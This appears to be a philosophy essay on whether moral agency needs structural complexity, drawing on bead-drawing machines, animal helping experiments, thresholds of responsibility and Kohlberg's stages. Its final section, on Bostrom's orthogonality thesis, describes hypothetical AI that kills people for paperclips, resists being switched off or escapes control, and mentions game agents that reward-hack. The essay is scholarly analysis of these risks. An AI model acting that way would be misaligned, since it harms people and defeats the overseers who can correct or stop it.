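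A much simpler machine than MENACE could make more important decisions. Suppose a single matchbox contains red and blue beads, one colour for each of two medicines. A device draws a bead and gives a patient the corresponding medicine. If the patient recovers, the device puts the bead back with another of the same colour. If not, it throws the bead away. To an observer who sees the treatments and recoveries but not the beads, the device is interactive and adaptive, and it is autonomous in whatever sense MENACE is. It can also save or kill people. It is therefore a moral agent on Floridi and Sanders's definition, and if that definition is right, moral agency requires almost no complexity.

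But, as with the four-line program, nothing inside the device would change if we replaced the medicines with two flavours of ice cream. On this account, the device is a moral agent because we have connected it to patients, not because of how it is organised. That is a strange result if moral agency is supposed to be a capacity of the agent.

### Opening the box

An obvious objection is that the device should not stop being a moral agent when someone opens its case. If a hospital bought it in a sealed case, it would count as a moral agent for the nurses but not for the technician who opened the case to clean it. Floridi and Sanders accept something very like this for software. They think a description without the code is appropriate for commercial programs, since the user can't read the code. A company could then turn its product from an agent into a non-agent by publishing the code, without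 changing how the program runs.

Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency arbitrary. They argue that we can compare levels of abstraction and prefer those that are more informative, explain more or fit the evidence better. This is a fair reply, but the description of MENACE that includes the beads seems better on all these counts. It explains why the machine improves, and it lets us calculate the probability of the next move. So if we choose the most informative level, MENACE is not an agent.

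They could answer that the same would happen to a human brain described by the laws of physics, and we wouldn't conclude that people are not agents. This is a good reason not to insist on the most detailed description. But we still need another reason to ignore the beads, and the fact that a user can't see them is a poor one. Lucas makes the related criticism in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for morality is too artificial and too simple.

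Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, also use levels of abstraction, but to show how machines differ from people. They consider programs controlled by tables and contrast the user's view of such a program with its designer's view. If the program cannot modify its table, the designer can see a difference from a human being that the user may miss. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that even if the program can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, the designer keeps a strong share of the responsibility.

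The program could also be an agent even if the second conclusion is true. A son whose parents brought him up to steal is still a thief, though they may deserve much of the blame for his thefts. The first conclusion is a bigger problem for simple candidates. MENACE can change the numbers of beads in its boxes, but it can't change the rule for adding and removing them, which came from Michie. It avoids losing rather than winning because Michie chose to reward wins and penalise losses.

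### Being the source of harm

Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. They can concede this because they separate "accountability" from responsibility. An agent is accountable for some good or evil if it is the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as meaning to do it. Ordinary usage doesn't separate the two so clearly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the concept of responsibility sometimes overlaps with those of accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. But if "accountable" only means being the source of something, then whether the device with the beads is a moral agent is a different question from the one we started with.

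Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), defends the more traditional conception. She lists five conditions for an action that we can evaluate morally: (1) the agent has an internal state that includes beliefs, desires and an intending to act; (2) it does something outwardly; (3) the internal state causes what it does; (4) the behaviour has an effect in the world; and (5) the effect is on someone or something that can be helped or harmed. Johnson allows that computers plausibly meet the last four. If a program switches off a life-support machine, for example, its internal states cause an outward event that harms a patient. But she denies that computers have mental states, and adds that even if we said they did, they would lack the intending to act that comes from an agent's freedom.

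The device with the beads clearly fails the first condition, because it does not believe that the patient is ill or want her to recover. Floridi and Sanders reply that an agent's mental states are hard to observe from outside, and that we should judge whether it plays the "moral game" before asking whether it intends to. They also consider artificial agents free in the sense that they could have acted differently. The device could have drawn a different bead, but so could a blindfolded child, and we wouldn't usually say that the child chose its color.

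Johnson also argues that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency because they separate a machine from the people who design and use it. The original MENACE supports her point, since a person has to open its boxes, draw the beads, make the moves and carry out the rewards and penalties. An observer who sees only the moves will credit the machine with work that its operator does. A computer version needs no operator, so it is a better candidate for moral agency, though someone still had to write it and decide what it was for.

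Floridi and Sanders's best reply is that morality involves more than assigning blame. Parents tell small children that they have done something good or bad before the children are responsible for it, and a search-and-rescue dog may save someone's life while thinking of the search as a game. We can identify the dog as the source of something good without deciding that it deserves praise. They also mention Oedipus, who did his best not to kill his father but was still the one who killed him. This example is less useful because Oedipus is an ordinary moral agent with an excuse. He could have been to blame if he had known who the man was, whereas nothing the device could learn about its patients would make it to blame.

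The reply shows that it can be useful to identify the source of a harm when nobody is to blame. If the device is killing patients, we should stop it and change it before we settle whose fault it was. Floridi and Sanders propose a scale of censure that runs from monitoring and modification, through isolation, to deletion. They also find that almost all the guidelines in a professional code for computer scientists would make sense as requirements on artificial agents. But engineers require a bridge to carry ten tonnes, and close it if it can't, without thinking that it has a duty. Brey (2014) proposes the more modest term "moral factors" for the components of a network that have moral implications, as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. The term seems to describe the device accurately.

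### Machine agency without inner experience

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that a machine could be morally responsible in situations where no human is, whether or not anyone could punish it. His main argument is based on the problem of other minds. We never observe other people's inner experiences, so if moral agency required certain experiences, we couldn't confirm that other people are moral agents. Since we hold people responsible anyway, Tollon thinks we should define moral agency by what a system's states do. He also denies that a moral agent must be a moral patient.

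A critic can answer that a condition may be necessary even if we can't check it directly. I can't observe whether my neighbour feels anything, but he is built and behaves like me, so I have good reason to believe he does. Tollon's argument works better against someone who demands proof of experience from machines but not from people.

Even if he is right, this gives us no reason to count the device with the beads as a moral agent. We can look inside it and see that, whether or not it has experiences, none of its states plays the role of a belief about the patient, a wish for her recovery or a reason for choosing red. Tollon himself remarks that nobody thinks a robot vacuum cleaner is complex enough to be an agent as humans are, and asks whether becoming an agent is simply a matter of complexity. A machine with functional states rich enough for his account might be a moral agent without consciousness,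 as Semler also believes, but it would probably not be simple.

### Moral emotions without scrutiny

Animals are stronger candidates for moral agency than the matchboxes, because many of them plainly want things and notice how others are faring. In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Rowlands argues that this can be enough for a moral motive. On his account, an emotion has moral content if it would be misguided unless some moral claim were true. Suppose you resent a friend for cheating you at cards. Your resentment is misguided unless he has treated you wrongly, so it involves a moral claim even if you never put that claim into words. Similarly, an animal's distress at another's suffering has moral content if the distress would be misguided unless the suffering were bad. The animal only has to be reliably sensitive to suffering and act because of that sensitivity, without having to think "suffering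 is bad".

Rowlands imagines a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin is glad when others are happy and sad when they suffer, and he regularly helps them because of these feelings. But he never examines his feelings or asks whether he ought to act on them. It would be odd to say that his kindness has nothing moral about it. If we accept that his kindness is in some way moral, we need a reason to judge an animal with the same feelings differently.

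Someone who shares Korsgaard's demand for reflection will say that Myshkin can't control his feelings unless he scrutinizes them. Rowlands replies that scrutiny is just another mental process. If Myshkin doesn't control his feelings, it is unclear why he would control his thoughts about them, or why thoughts about those thoughts would help. Rowlands calls the belief that control appears at the higher level the "miracle-of-the-meta". Watson similarly objects that second-order desires are only more desires.

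The reply is convincing about control. But like the boy who sees people as Huck does and cannot examine his motives, Myshkin acts from moral motives, and it is less clear that he is answerable for what he does. Rowlands claims only that animals have moral motives.

### Rats that open doors

The argument shows that animals could have moral motives, and experiments can help us find out whether they do. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported a well-known experiment in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011). They housed rats in pairs for two weeks. Then, for an hour a day over 12 days, they shut one rat from each pair in a narrow plastic tube and put the other in the arena around it. Only the free rat could open the tube's door, and nobody had taught it how. Of the 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions with no trapped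 rat. When the free rats were given both a tube holding their cagemate and a tube holding five chocolate chips, they opened both, and the cagemate got about one and a half chips on average.

The rats might have wanted company rather than their cagemate's freedom. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested this by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate arena, and the free rats kept opening it. However, Silberberg and colleagues argue in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014) that contact is still the better explanation. A rat that has learned to open a door to get company may keep opening it for some time after the company stops.

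The free rat may also open the door to relieve its own distress at seeing the other rat trapped. Carvalheiro and colleagues tested this in *Helping Behavior in Rats When an Escape Alternative Is Present* (2019) by adding a dark compartment where the free rat could retreat. All but one of the rats with this compartment still learned to open the tube, but they took longer than rats without it. This suggests that relief from distress explains only part of the behavior. The rest isn't necessarily concern, since the rats could also have been curious or wanted company.

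An older experiment tested whether monkeys would give up food to avoid hurting another monkey. In *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (1964), Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris trained 15 monkeys to pull two chains for food. They then set up one of the chains so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in plain view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain, though it gave them only half as much food. Of the rest, one pulled neither chain for 5 days and another for 12.

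These monkeys went hungry rather than pull the chain, so they must have strongly disliked what happened when they pulled it. But they could have disliked the sight and sound of a monkey in pain the way they would dislike a loud alarm. In that case they learned much as MENACE does, by becoming less likely to repeat a choice that had a bad result. Monkeys that had received shocks themselves were more likely to hold back. This could be out of concern, since they knew what a shock feels like, or out of fear, since the signs of a shock would frighten them more.

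To tell concern from aversion, we would want to know whether the animal still cares what happens to another animal that it can no longer see or hear. None of these experiments settles that. They make Rowlands's reading of the animals reasonable, but other readings remain reasonable too.

### What the candidates amount to

Even if the rats did act from concern, hardly anyone would say that the seven of the 30 that never learned to open the door behaved badly, and no one could ask the other 23 to justify opening it. Rowlands himself accepts the usual reply to his opponents, that such animals are moral subjects and not moral agents. The table applies the different senses of "moral agent" to programs and animals, and classifies the rats as Rowlands would if their motive was concern.

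| Sense of "moral agent" | Device that chooses medicines by drawing beads | Rat that frees its cagemate from concern |
|---|---|---|
| Source of good or evil | Yes, on a suitable level of abstraction | Yes |
| Has moral obligations | No, only requirements that people place on it | No |
| Acts competently in moral matters | Only in producing good results at one task | In a few familiar situations |
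| Acts for moral reasons | No | Yes |
| Open to praise and blame | No | No |

The device is simple enough to refute the claim that moral agency requires structural complexity, but it is a moral agent only in the sense of being a source of good or evil. The rat comes closer to being a moral agent, but its brain is far from simple, and it isn't responsible for what it does. A defender of the claim can therefore accept both examples. But if Rowlands is right, the defender can't argue that acting from a moral motive requires the structure for scrutinising one's motives, and has to argue instead that responsibility requires it.

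## Whether there is a minimum or only degrees

Newborn babies are not moral agents and most adults are, but memory, self-control and the understanding of other people develop gradually. If there is a minimum, a child must at some point cross it by improving very slightly, and it is hard to see how so small an improvement could make her answerable for what she does. If moral agency instead comes only in degrees, there is no threshold k for every moral agent to reach. A defender of the complexity requirement would then have to revise it to say only that more structure makes for more moral agency.

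### Rawls's range property

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, uses the idea of a range property to explain how an all-or-nothing status can rest on a capacity that varies. A thing has a range property if it falls anywhere within a certain range. His example is being inside a circle. A point near the edge is just as much inside the circle as the centre is.

Rawls applies this idea to what he calls moral personality, which consists of the capacity for a conception of one's own good and the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. Everyone who has these capacities to a minimum degree has a claim to equal justice. Someone with an unusual gift for impartiality may make a better judge and enjoy the benefits of that office, but she has no greater claim to basic liberties.

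Rawls was asking to whom we owe equal justice, not who is a moral agent. He argued that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice and left open whether it is necessary. He counted capacities that have yet to develop, so infants qualify as moral persons. Infants can't be held responsible for what they do, so a moral person in Rawls's sense need not be a moral agent.

Suppose we could measure a being's capacity to act on moral reasons and answer for its actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every being at or above some threshold k is a moral agent. If a wise judge and a thoughtless nineteen-year-old both reach k, neither is more of a moral agent than the other, even if their capacities differ greatly.

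### Differences above the line

In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) compares thresholds of this kind to a rule that makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. If height matters that much, why doesn't someone seven feet tall rank above someone barely over six? He thinks Rawls gives no good reason to ignore differences above the minimum.

Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, finds a reason in respect, which he argues requires us to treat people as "opaque" and pay attention only to their outward features as agents. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, explains this as not acting on assessments of the basic capacities of people who are above the minimum. He doesn't deny that these people differ in their capacities. Suppose an official at a polling station tested everyone's reasoning and gave the best reasoners two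 votes. The other voters could reasonably feel insulted, even if the test was accurate.

Carter's reason applies only partly to responsibility. It would also be insulting to tell a grown woman that nobody blames her for lying because she isn't very bright. But we often have to look inside people to blame them fairly. If a man leaves a gate open and a child wanders onto the road, we want to know whether he understood the danger and could think clearly. Opacity is therefore a better reason for giving people equal rights than for holding them equally responsible.

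Andersson (2022), in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, defends Rawls by pointing out that his account covers only distributive justice, which concerns fair terms of cooperation. It is therefore natural to look for the capacities people need to cooperate. Andersson adds that differences above the minimum don't affect anyone's status because they depend on morally arbitrary factors, such as luck in one's talents. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, rejects this kind of argument even for moral equality. The argument is weaker for responsibility, because if a boy has poor judgement through bad luck, that seems to be a reason to blame him less than someone with better judgement.

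The point about cooperation is more useful here. A person can play chess badly, but can't play at all without knowing how the pieces move. Similarly, a being may need some minimum understanding to take part in asking for reasons, giving them and changing its mind because of them. This would explain why moral agency has a threshold, even though some people are much better at these things than others.

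### Where to draw the line

Showing that moral agency has a minimum would not tell us exactly where the threshold is. The 2025 paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes the objection to differences above the threshold from the objection to the threshold itself. The second objection is that if some degree of a capacity is enough for a status and a very slightly lower degree is not, such a small difference does not seem to justify the change in status.

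A common reply is that the threshold is merely vague. The philosopher Allen Buchanan bases moral status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. He accepts that its lower boundary may be fuzzy, but says we can still identify clear cases. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, this reply confuses vagueness with arbitrariness. A threshold is vague if some cases have no definite answer, and arbitrary if we lack a sufficient reason for putting it at one level instead of another. Arneson allows that the threshold might be a band of indeterminate cases, but he still finds the band's exact position arbitrary.

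We could avoid the problem by finding a property that doesn't come in degrees. Ebert, in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness as a basis for equal moral status. But that capacity can't be what makes someone a moral agent, since a baby who feels pain has it and isn't a moral agent. Frankfurt's second-order volitions look more promising, because a being either has one or doesn't.

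Requiring second-order volitions would give moral agency a sharp minimum, but two examples from Arneson suggest that it is the wrong one. In the first, some deer are exactly like other deer except that, when they are in heat, they feel a passing revulsion against their ordinary desires to graze and eat, and briefly will those desires to stop. The revulsion doesn't come from any reasoning and has no further consequences. These deer have a second-order volition, but it would be strange to call them persons and not the other deer. In the second, beings on another planet reason carefully about what is good and almost always act accordingly. Since their desires rarely conflict with their judgement, they never form desires about their desires. Arneson would still count them as full moral agents.

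*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a different response, the "moderate discontinuity view". On this view, crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference to a being's status, and any large difference comes mainly from how far beyond the threshold the being is. The view has a serious drawback as an account of moral status, because it rules out holding both that all persons are equal and that they rank far above other animals. This is much less of a problem for moral agency, since we already think that some people are more responsible for what they do than others.

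### Responsibility in degrees

In *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility*, D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson (2013) adapt Fischer and Ravizza's account so that responsibility comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza require the process behind an action to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but one possible situation in which it leads the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise is enough. Coates and Swenson ask how different that situation would have to be from the actual one. Suppose one shoplifter would have put a coat back if he had noticed that the shop was struggling, while another would have done so only if he had learned that the owner's children were starving. On their view, the first is more responsive to reasons and, other things being equal, more responsible for the theft. They also hold that the more intelligible the pattern of reasons a person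 recognises, the better that person is at recognising reasons.

Dana Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that how much praise or blame someone deserves depends partly on how hard it is to do the right thing, in effort or in sacrifice. Two witnesses who lie in court may be equally good at recognising and responding to reasons. But if one would have lost an afternoon by telling the truth and the other would have lost his job, the second is less to blame.

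But the second witness is no less a moral agent. He can understand and act on moral reasons as well as the first can, and he would be just as much to blame if his employer changed its mind. So blame for particular actions can come in degrees even if moral agency is all-or-nothing. Coates and Swenson describe how some people are generally more responsive to moral reasons than others, which is a better reason to think that agency itself varies.

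Even if moral agency comes in degrees, there could be a minimum. People can speak Welsh more or less well, but someone who knows no Welsh doesn't speak it at all. Likewise, a system that can't recognise any moral reason doesn't respond to moral reasons, however well it responds to temperature. The four-unit network that is supposed to weigh promises against harm isn't even a slightly responsible agent if its units don't represent promises or harm.

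We can combine a minimum with degrees by letting responsibility start at zero at the threshold and grow from there. If c is someone's capacity on the scale from 0 to 1, the simplest formula is

R = 0 if c < k, and R = (c − k)/(1 − k) if c ≥ k.

Suppose the threshold k is 0.5 and two teenagers have capacities of 0.49 and 0.51. On a pure threshold view, the first is not responsible at all and the second is fully responsible. On the combined view, their responsibility is 0 and 0.02. Lowering k to 0.48 would make the first teenager fully responsible on the threshold view, but would raise his responsibility only to about 0.02 on the combined view. We might still have no reason to prefer one value of k to the other, but the choice would matter much less.

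### Different kinds of agency

A capacity can also grow without bringing a being any closer to moral agency. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. A bacterium has basic agency because it pursues goals and adjusts to its surroundings. Full autonomous agency requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options and examining one's values. Moral agents can guide their actions by moral requirements and be held responsible for meeting them. A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and acts purposefully, but it doesn't deserve blame.

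On this view, a bacterium that became twice as good at finding sugar would have more basic agency but still no moral agency, and it would be no closer to deserving blame. This explains why a bacterium is not a moral agent at all, rather than a very bad one.

But Formosa and colleagues allow degrees within the kinds. They treat autonomy as a spectrum and describe a limited sort of moral agency that emerges along a continuum. In their example, one toaster burns people, and another has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns. Neither is a moral agent. They then imagine a toaster that turns on the light because it has deliberated about its obligation to warn people. Even this toaster can do very little, and they say that only something that can deliberate across a sufficiently varied range of new cases might count as a limited moral agent. So we still have to decide how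 much variety is the minimum for limited moral agency.

The deliberating toaster example also shows two ways to fall short of moral agency. The toaster might not grasp obligations at all, or it might grasp them in only one situation. Adding new situations would fix only the second problem.

### Stages in children's moral reasoning

Children provide evidence about whether these abilities appear suddenly or gradually. Nailer uses a theory by the psychologist Josef Perner to connect his two sorts of moral agency to different kinds of mental representation. Basic moral agency requires the ability to represent situations other than the present one, as a child does when she pretends that a banana is a telephone. Flexible moral agency requires understanding representations as representations, for example by realising that another person has a false belief. Nailer takes pretend play and recognising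 oneself in a mirror as signs of the first, and understanding other minds and being able to inhibit a response as signs of the second. These are new kinds of ability, but children acquire them at somewhat different ages.

Lawrence Kohlberg studied the reasons that older children give. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it. Someone who says yes can score as highly as someone who says no, because the score depends on the reasons. Kohlberg described six stages:

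1. avoiding punishment and obeying authority
2. serving one's own interests and making fair exchanges
3. being a good person in the eyes of those one is close to
4. upholding the law and the social order
5. respecting basic rights and a social contract
6. following universal ethical principles

*A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) followed 58 boys for twenty years, starting when they were 10, 13 or 16. The boys generally moved up Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning one at a time and rarely fell back. They averaged around stage 2 at age ten and around stage 3 by their late teens. Few reached stage 5. If moral agency required stage 5 reasoning, most adults would not be moral agents, so the minimum must be much lower.

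Kohlberg's stages depend on a reason's subject as well as its structure, since only certain subjects, such as rights, count as stage 5. Michael Commons and colleagues tried to isolate structure in their Model of Hierarchical Complexity. In this model, a task is of a higher order than others if it is defined in terms of two or more of them, organises them, and does so in a way that is not arbitrary. It is then one order above the highest of them. For example, to work out 3 × (4 + 5), one has to add first and then multiply the result, so the task organises addition and multiplication. Doing a hundred unrelated additions takes longer than doing one, but it is not a higher-order task.

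A moral example is a child who can tell both that taking a coat breaks a rule and that its owner will be cold without it. If she can use both facts to decide whether a freezing person may take the coat, she is doing a higher-order task than making either judgement alone.

### Do the stages measure moral judgement?

Theo Dawson tested whether scores for hierarchical complexity agree with scores for moral stage. In *A Comparison of Three Developmental Stage Scoring Systems* (2002), she compared three sets of interviews with 209 people aged 5 to 86. Raters used Kohlberg's system for interviews about moral dilemmas, a system by Cheryl Armon for interviews about the good life, and a system based on hierarchical complexity for interviews about education. All three systems appeared to measure the same underlying ability. In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Developmental Assessments* (2003), Dawson,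 Yiyu Xie and Mark Wilson scored 378 moral judgement interviews, with people from the same age range, using both Kohlberg's system and one based on hierarchical complexity. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92.

The agreement is impressive because the second system doesn't reward any particular moral idea. The wide age range probably helped, since almost any two things that increase during childhood are correlated. Between ages 5 and 18, for instance, taller people tend to know more words. But in the second study both systems scored the same interviews, so age alone is unlikely to explain why they agree so closely.

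The result is good evidence that sophisticated moral justifications are more hierarchically complex than simple ones, but it doesn't show that moral judgement itself requires the same complexity. A girl who says that stealing is wrong "because you'd go to prison" gets a low score for her reason, but she may still judge that stealing is wrong. Much younger children treat some acts as wrong whatever an adult says. Huckleberry Finn would also do badly in an interview about why he protected Jim, though on Arpaly's reading he acted for a good moral reason.

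A defender of the requirement could answer that moral agents must be able to justify themselves, since holding people responsible involves asking them for reasons. That makes some ability to justify necessary, but not a sophisticated one. A ten-year-old who says "she'd be sad, and I wouldn't like it if she took mine" has given a reason that others can dispute. The interviews also leave out everyone too young to be interviewed, so they can't show what the simplest moral judgement involves.

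A higher-order task does not necessarily require a system with many parts. A pocket calculator can work out 3 × (4 + 5), although this task organises two others, addition and multiplication. The order of a task constrains how a system must arrange its operations, but the amount of structure the system needs also depends on the knowledge required to carry them out.

### The same theft at three, ten and sixteen

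Suppose three children, aged three, ten and sixteen, each take a £10 note from their aunt's handbag after their mother has told them not to touch it. The three-year-old can say only that Mummy said no, though he starts to cry when he sees that his aunt is upset. The ten-year-old says that his aunt needed the money and that he would be angry if she took his. The sixteen-year-old weighs the £10 his aunt owes him against her right to decide when to repay him and the trust she showed the family by leaving her bag in the hall. He says that the debt didn't entitle him to take the money.

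For illustration, if their capacities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the three views give the following degrees of responsibility.

| View | Age 3 | Age 10 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Degrees only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Threshold, then degrees | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On the threshold view, the two older boys are equally moral agents. Their mother may still blame the ten-year-old less, perhaps because he finds it harder to resist temptation, but this partly excuses him without making him less of a moral agent. On the degree view, she should blame him less because he is less of a moral agent. Each boy's punishment might be the same whichever view she held, so it would be hard to tell her view from her behaviour.

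The three-year-old is a better test. On the pure degree view he deserves a little blame, and on the other two he deserves none. His mother may scold him anyway, but she could be teaching him to respect other people's property without thinking that he deserves blame. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), compares the way parents treat young children to a rehearsal that gradually turns into a performance. Rehearsing is different from performing a little, so the comparison favours a minimum over the pure degree view. But if the change is gradual, there may be no day on which the boy first becomes answerable for what he takes.

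## Intelligences without ethics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a being could be much more intelligent than any human and not care what happens to anyone. In most children, moral understanding grows along with intelligence, but on Bostrom's view nothing guarantees that a mind far more complex than ours would understand morality at least as well as we do and care about it.

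### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one pursued for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. If a woman works only to pay for her sailing, sailing may be a final goal, but working is an instrumental one. On this view, even a highly intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to calculate the digits of pi forever.

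His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including us. It has nothing against people, and would keep a promise to them if that led to more paperclips. The argument behind the example has two premises:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding the means to one's goals.
2. Skill at finding means doesn't settle which final goals one has.
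3. Therefore, a being could be extremely intelligent and have a final goal that gives no weight to anyone else.

The first premise is largely a definition. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a fully rational being couldn't have certain goals. Someone who thinks it is irrational to care only about paperclips can therefore still accept his conclusion.

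The second premise resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning that killing is wrong would not make the paperclip maximiser stop killing unless it already wanted to avoid doing wrong. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate on their own, a very intelligent being might never acquire them, or its desire for paperclips might override them.

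### Judging without caring

This leaves open whether the paperclip maximiser makes moral judgements. It might know that people call killing "wrong" and predict when they will say so, just as an anthropologist can know which foods a religion forbids without thinking that anyone should avoid them. Or it might judge for itself that killing people is wrong and kill them anyway. In that case, we would also want to know whether the judgement could ever have stopped it.

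| Imagined being | Judges that killing is wrong | Could hold back for that reason | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only predicts what people call wrong | No | No | No |
| Judges, but no moral reason can move it | Yes | No | No |
| Judges and could hold back, but kills | Yes | Yes | Yes, a wicked one |

The being in the last row is like a murderer who could have stopped himself, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that enough complexity makes a moral agent. The being in the middle row is harder to classify. It recognises that killing is wrong, and it would stop if killing meant fewer paperclips. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, that might make it responsible for the killings. But it still isn't a moral agent in the full sense, because it can't act for moral reasons.

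Some philosophers, known as strong moral internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If they are right, no being could sincerely make such judgments and be indifferent to them. In 2018, Olle Häggström used this view to construct an argument against the orthogonality thesis. According to the argument, if there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them too and would therefore be motivated to act on them.

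The premises have a fair amount of support. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung adds that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer metaethicists hold both views than one would expect from these figures.

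Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how intelligent beings will behave. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation to behave ethically. Strong internalists usually accept that she could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't mean what it said. If internalism is true, the being therefore belongs in the first row of the table rather than the middle one.

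A realist might object that a being without sincere moral judgements doesn't know that killing is wrong, and so is less knowledgeable than we supposed. That may be true, but the being would still be far more complex than a human and have no ethics.

### Reflecting on one's goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument that AI could wipe out humanity relies on two notions of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But a machine that could escape our control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters in the situation. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child, unlike a chess program, can consider that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and so may let the child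 win.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing system AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it must be able to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of this would be unable to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but think it needs substantial new arguments for general intelligence. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies by defending the argument for existential risk, though Häggström had himself raised the internalist objection to the thesis.

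Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to make certain thoughts inaccessible to such a system. But Dung points out that a system can have a thought without having a motive to act on it. AlphaGo+++ could ask whether winning is worthwhile and even reach the correct answer. If winning is all it wants, it has no reason of its own to adopt another goal, since it would then win less often.

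Peter Railton suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethically relevant features may develop from a common root. If so, it might be hard to build a highly intelligent system without moral abilities. Dung replies, similarly, that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence could therefore be better at moral philosophy than anyone in history and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

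But people do seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, and Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. He first suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because if those were our only final goals, concern for others wouldn't be one of them, yet people sometimes starve themselves for a cause.

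His second suggestion is better. Perhaps human reasoning can change human goals, while something separate from reasoning fixes the goals of many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that scores what the system does, and training makes the system better at getting high scores. This method can make a system very good at maximising almost any reward function. Some systems trained on video games have become skilful at something pointless, moving in circles to collect points indefinitely instead of playing as their designers intended.

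Dung leaves open whether one could use just as many different reward functions to train a system that copes with a wide range of real-world tasks. If only some would work, complex abilities would constrain a system's goals. He argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain goals.

Bostrom also allows that an agent may have instrumental reasons to change its final goals. Suppose others can inspect the paperclip maximiser's goals and will trade with it only if it values keeping its word for its own sake. It might then make honesty a final goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. But it has this reason to become honest only while it needs partners who can check its goals.

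### Learning what one wants

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) thinks that reasoning influences final goals more than Bostrom allows, because a machine would have to learn even the goal of maximising paperclips, which is too complicated for anyone to program in advance. Programmers would have to decide, for example, whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they would snap on first use. If a paperclip has to be useful for clipping paper, the machine would also need to leave some paper and some people.

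Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by using overall coherence as its standard for whether a goal is the right one. The objection he is answering is that if the machine has such a standard, meeting it seems to be the machine's real final goal, and if it has none, any change of goal is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we could say that he has found a better goal, or that he has worked out what his vague goal of happiness involved. Petersen sees no sharp line between these descriptions, and so none between reasoning about means and reasoning about ends.

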